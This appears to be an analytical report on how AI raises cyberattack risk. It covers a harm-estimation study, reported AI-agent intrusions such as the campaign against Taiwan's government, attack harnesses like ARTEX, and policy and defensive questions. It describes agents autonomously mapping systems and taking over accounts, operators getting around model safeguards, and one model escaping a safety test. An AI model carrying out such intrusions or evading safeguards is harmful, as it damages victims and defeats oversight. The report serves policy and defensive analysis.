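| 1 | Phishing | Largest rise of the nine |
| 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Rise |
| 2 | Stealing and selling access to companies | Rise |
| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Rise |
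| 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rise |
| 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Fall |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure | Rise |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Rise |
| 5 | Espionage | Fall |

For each attack, the researchers first estimated the yearly harm in a world where AI gives attackers no real help:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

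The figures came from past incidents and published reports, and an expert reviewed each set. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each necessary step, given that the previous one worked. Because the factors are multiplied together, modest changes compound. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the harm would slightly more than double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

To link these factors to what AI can do, the researchers then used two tests. Cybench has 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that an agent must find, exploit or fix. In October 2025, the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench, by OpenAI's o3 in the coding agent Codex. They asked experts to estimate each factor assuming that attackers had AI capable of solving tasks up to a certain difficulty.

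The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered only ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that required 50 estimates each, with ranges and reasons. They made their estimates separately, discussed them and then revised them. For the other attacks, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

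To combine the estimates, a program picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. The output is a spread of possible yearly harms, which is wider when the experts are unsure or disagree.

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose for seven of the nine attacks. It rose considerably further assuming AI could solve every task in both tests. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine attacks, and AI did not consistently help either weak or strong attackers more. There was also no clear sign that AI would let ransomware gangs move from attacking small companies to attacking large ones.

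The two falls are hard to take at face value. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. But part of the fall comes from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the average depends on the lowest possible value a, the most likely value m and the highest possible value b:

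mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert then says that AI raises the most likely value to 12, with a range from 8 to 16, the mean falls to 12. The calculated risk roughly halves even though the expert thinks AI makes things worse. Murray and colleagues describe this narrowing of ranges and accept that it contributed to the falls in estimated risk.

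The simulated experts were also more cautious than the human ones. On ransomware against small companies, where the researchers could compare them, the two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors together gave increases in total harm that differed between the groups by more than a factor of ten in some cases. If the same is true of the other eight attacks, the study's figures for them are too low. The human estimates have problems too. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

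AI raised the estimated harm most for phishing, which involves writing persuasive messages and researching victims, but Cybench and BountyBench cover technical puzzles and software flaws. Their scores therefore provide little support for the phishing estimate, though it may well be right. Murray and colleagues list the lack of tests for persuasion and victim research among the study's limitations. They describe all their figures as illustrative and advise against using them for decisions.

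The inputs are also out of date. According to the simulated experts, the AI of October 2025 could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits against large infrastructure. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case in which it believed AI had helped develop an attacker's exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The attacker, a criminal, planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google thinks it may have prevented this. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the UK institute's hardest range in every run, and three models had met Booz Allen's standard for full autonomous capability. These tests use different tasks, so their results can't go directly into the study's formula. But for attackers with access to the best current models, the estimates that assume perfect scores are probably a better guide than those based on October 2025 scores.

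### What attackers have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected and stopped. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the intrusion work, from exploring the target to organising stolen data. They targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

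If that percentage measured the attackers' working hours, people would have done only 10–20% of the usual work, so the same team could have run five to ten times as many intrusions. But it may count actions instead of hours, and the work left to people may have been the hardest part. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that some security critics were sceptical, and CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* recalls that researchers observed the campaign still needed a lot of human work.

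CyberScoop's article mainly covers a later case, a July 2026 attack on an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. The Israeli security company Dream published an analysis of the attack in August. The attackers used open-source models and two free agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that in four days the agents mapped 21 connected systems, took control of 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Up to eight agents worked at once, and they decided for themselves which systems to examine next. They then scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and several energy companies for weaknesses.

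People chose the target, set the objective and assembled the system. Dream stresses that this took careful tuning and "more work than 'just' running a model." Cris Thomas of Semgrep, the code-scanning company, similarly told Reuters that a capable operator must have been in charge (Blanchard and Satter, 2026, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*).

Taiwan's digital ministry described an attack that mixed manual work with AI agents, so Tenable overstates the case when it writes that the ministry confirmed a near-autonomous attack. Almost all the detail comes from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters, so reports that repeat Dream's figures do not independently confirm them.

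Still, the case helps distinguish the kinds of help AI gives attackers. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that the ministry's cybersecurity administration said AI agents make attacks faster, cheaper and more scalable. There is less evidence of a gain in skill. Tenable reports that the agents relied on weak passwords, misconfigured systems and publicly known methods, all of which a competent human attacker could also have used, though more slowly.

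A smaller case from the same summer went worse for the attacker. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the files of one person in China who was running the Chinese model DeepSeek in Hermes. After the operator set the initial task, the agent looked for known flaws, chose which were worth pursuing and searched for vulnerable systems. From about 25,000 possible targets it sampled around 100, probed about 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but it did not get into any of them. Working by hand, the same person stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

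The person and the AI attacked different products, so their results can't be compared fairly. Unit 42 thinks the agent came close to breaking in, since the targets' settings happened to block it, and says the agent did hundreds of hours of research in minutes. But an attacker gains little from fast research if none of it leads to a break-in. The agent also exposed the operation by accidentally publishing the operator's files.

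Tenable groups these two cases with five others as seven "incidents", although one of the seven involved no attacker, only a model escaping from a safety test. It concludes that AI was "additive, not transformative" in the attacks, because the methods were familiar and AI mainly changed their speed and how much the agents did at once. In one case, an agent diagnosed a failed step and corrected it within 31 seconds.

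Tenable also argues that the barrier to such attacks has collapsed, because one person built tools comparable to those used against Taiwan. Even if the tools were comparable, only the Taiwan attackers' agents gained access to their targets. Dream attributes this success to the care that went into adapting the attackers' system, although weaker defences could also explain the difference.

Known cases are a poor guide to how often attackers use AI. Anthropic could investigate its case because the attackers used its service. Unit 42 learned of its case only because of the agent's mistake, and Dream worked from an archive it found online. Careful attackers who run models on their own machines may leave no comparable evidence. But security companies also have more reason to publish a report on an AI attack than on an ordinary one that used the same weak passwords, which can make AI use seem more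 common than it is.

### Succeeding through volume

By autumn, attackers were also using ready-made penetration-testing harnesses. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described real intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX, a platform that coordinates several AI agents, and similar tools. The group's November update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported that attackers were increasingly moving from asking a chatbot for help to running such systems.

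TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* (November 2026) explains why these tools can work without any brilliant new attack. Most of them run familiar scanners. A conventional scanner only lists what it finds, and a person then has to decide which odd results are worth pursuing. An agent pursues them itself, one after another, and changes its approach when something fails, so it can find the one result that matters even if it wastes a lot of effort on false positives.

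This mainly changes the cost of attention. Many organisations have old web applications that nobody has tested thoroughly. An attack on one is worthwhile for a criminal if

chance of success × value of success > cost of trying

Suppose breaking into an application would earn a criminal $2,000 and has a 5% chance of working, so an attempt brings in $100 on average. Attempts would lose money overall if each took a day of an expert's time at $500, but would be profitable if an agent could do each one for $20, even with no change in the application's defences or the criminal's skill. TrustedSec says limited attacker attention "was never a control", meaning a security measure.

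In Murray and colleagues' study, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main source of extra harm. This seems to conflict with TrustedSec's account only because the two mean different things by an attempt. In the study, each whole attack is one attempt, while TrustedSec is mostly describing many small tries against one target. Those tries would raise the chance of success in the study's formula. Cheaper attacks could also increase the number of attacks, but the simulated experts expected a lack of infrastructure and the risk of arrest to limit that increase.

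High-volume attacks are noisy, which is a drawback for attackers. In one ARTEX intrusion, the agent generated hundreds of logged events while trying to take control of a single web server. TrustedSec argues that organisations have become too tolerant of constant scanning and should limit automated testing they have not agreed to. TrustedSec sells security testing, but organisations could follow this advice without buying any. The advice would help only those that act on their logs, and often nobody monitors the neglected applications that have become worth attacking.

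### Should policy target the model or the whole system?

If a good harness can make an ordinary model dangerous, restricting frontier models achieves less, and testing a model with little software around it would understate the risk. Booz Allen (2026) takes this view in the announcement of its Cyber Weapon Index: "The model is no longer the unit of risk. The system is." The Taiwan case supports this view, since the attackers used open-source models. So does dos Santos's experiment, in which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better with a specialised harness than with ordinary tools.

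If the model matters most, restricting access to the strongest models limits attackers to weaker ones until open-weight models catch up, and defenders can use the strongest models to fix flaws in the meantime. The Unit 42 case gives this view some support. The operator had also set up access to Claude and to an OpenAI model, and Unit 42 thinks the makers' controls pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was involved. The operator's attempts with DeepSeek all failed to get into the targets, though nobody knows whether a stronger model would have done better.

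The time gained is probably months. The UK institute's tests put one leading open-weight model about four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the task. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says most assessments expect China to have models like Mythos already or to develop them within about a year. System owners could patch many systems in several months, but only if they start at once.

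In both views, more credit for the model means less for the harness, although each can make the other more useful. The invented figures below show an attacker's chance of success against two kinds of target.

| What the attacker has | Well-defended target | Poorly defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, basic harness | 2% | 30% |
| Weaker model, good harness | 20% | 95% |
| Frontier model, basic harness | 20% | 80% |
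| Frontier model, good harness | 70% | 98% |

Against the well-defended target, an attacker with a basic harness loses 18 percentage points without the frontier model, and one with a good harness loses 50. Limits on access to frontier models would therefore be more valuable there if good harnesses spread. Against the poorly defended target, an attacker with a good harness loses only 3 points, so the limits make little difference.

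The real evidence roughly fits this pattern. The choice of model made little difference on dos Santos's practice network, where the harness was well prepared for the weaknesses. The agents in Taiwan got in through weak passwords and misconfigurations. There is less evidence about hard targets, because hardly anyone has published tests of strong and weak models, each with and without a good harness, against a well-defended network. If access limits help, they probably protect organisations that already have good security more than those that don't.

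Murray and colleagues' study leaves out access limits and assumes that attackers can use a model's full capabilities, because people have repeatedly got past the safeguards on frontier models. The researchers suggest that a later version could multiply the harm by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That would be an improvement, but the calculation should also include the harm an attacker could do with the next best model if they can't get the best one.

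Limits on harnesses would be harder to enforce than limits on models that run on their makers' servers. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that ARTEX's author withdrew it on 8 October, but that the FBI says modified copies and a paid edition are still in use. One copy contained a backdoor, so some people who downloaded it may have become victims themselves. Open-weight models are just as hard to recall. Defenders use the same kinds of tools, and a ban would probably affect them more than it would criminals.

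Companies and governments can more easily change how they test models. OpenAI's highest threshold in the rules that the Frontier Model Forum collected already refers to "a tool-augmented model." CSIS supports the 30-day government review of new frontier models that a White House order called for in June 2026. Reviewers could try each model in a basic harness and in the best one available to learn how much someone else's software could add, though they cannot test harnesses that do not exist yet. They have reason to leave a wider margin of safety before the release of an open-weight model, because the company cannot restrict it later, as it could a hosted model, if a better harness makes it more dangerous.

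### How much skill an attacker still needs

The availability of free harnesses does not show how much expertise an attacker needs. In September, SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* described an attacker who built an automated system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and some files of written instructions. The system harvested thousands of credentials in under six hours and fixed its own problems. The harness was simple, but the attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems before building it, and someone had written the instructions.

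Attackers can also buy harnesses. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that dark web sellers advertised a toolkit called Xantharox as custom-made attack AI, although it ran on open-source tools and public models, including Gemini. The toolkit would lose some of its ability if the companies supplying those models noticed the misuse and cut off access.

Dream and Tenable reach different conclusions partly because they describe different levels of success. Free software makes it easy to start an automated attack, as Tenable says, but succeeding against a chosen government seems to need the careful tuning that Dream describes. Each company also has a commercial reason for its emphasis. Dream's discovery is more impressive if the attacker was sophisticated, and Tenable's customers have more to worry about if attacking has become much easier. Succeeding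 will get easier if newer models can tune their own tools, as the Astra models did to some extent in the UK institute's tests.

### Defences and Booz Allen's 95% claim

Most test networks have nobody defending them, so success on them is not a good forecast of success against real networks. The lack of defenders is a weaker reason to doubt that these systems help attackers, because many real networks are not well watched either. In Taiwan, official alerts began on 20 July, more than two weeks after the agents had finished their four-day campaign, if Dream's dates are right. The ministry says its monitors detected the attack in July but does not give the day, so it is unclear whether anyone noticed in time to interfere.

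Defenders also gain from AI. CSIS argues that they could eventually gain the advantage, because AI can find flaws, watch for intruders and help with repairs faster than people can. But it warns of a dangerous period before these defences are in place, and says the best results so far come from controlled or pilot settings. Attackers can adopt a new model as soon as they get access to it, while a company has to test each repair before changing a system it depends on.

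Booz Allen reports a much larger defensive gain from countermeasures aimed at AI attackers, which reduced the attackers' success by more than 95% in its own testing. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* describes Guile, a product Booz Allen released at the same time, which plants false signals around a network. The signals lead an attacking agent away from valuable systems and into areas where defenders can watch it and cut it off.

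The idea is plausible because an agent has to judge what is real from the information it receives, and several models misjudged this in Anthropic's incidents earlier in the year. But Booz Allen's announcement omits the success rate before the countermeasures, the number of attempts, and the models and harnesses tested. A 95% reduction would leave a success rate of 4% if attackers had originally succeeded in 80% of attempts, or 0.5% if they had succeeded in 10%.

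Repeated attempts could also erode the benefit. With a 4% chance per attempt, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96²⁰). In practice the attempts would not be independent, because each one gives defenders another chance to notice the attacker and respond, which is part of what Guile is for. But attackers may adapt once such products become common, and the test used fully autonomous agents, whereas the documented attacks involved human operators. The figure is evidence that deception can work, but it is weaker evidence of how well it will work, at least until someone without a product to sell repeats the test.

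Ordinary fixes help regardless of how the attacker operates. Tenable traces the Taiwan break-ins mainly to weak passwords and badly configured sign-on systems. It sells software that looks for such problems, but an identity assessment by anyone else could also find many of them. At the company with the forgotten calendar group, removing the stray permission works equally well against a person, a cheap model in a good harness or a frontier model.
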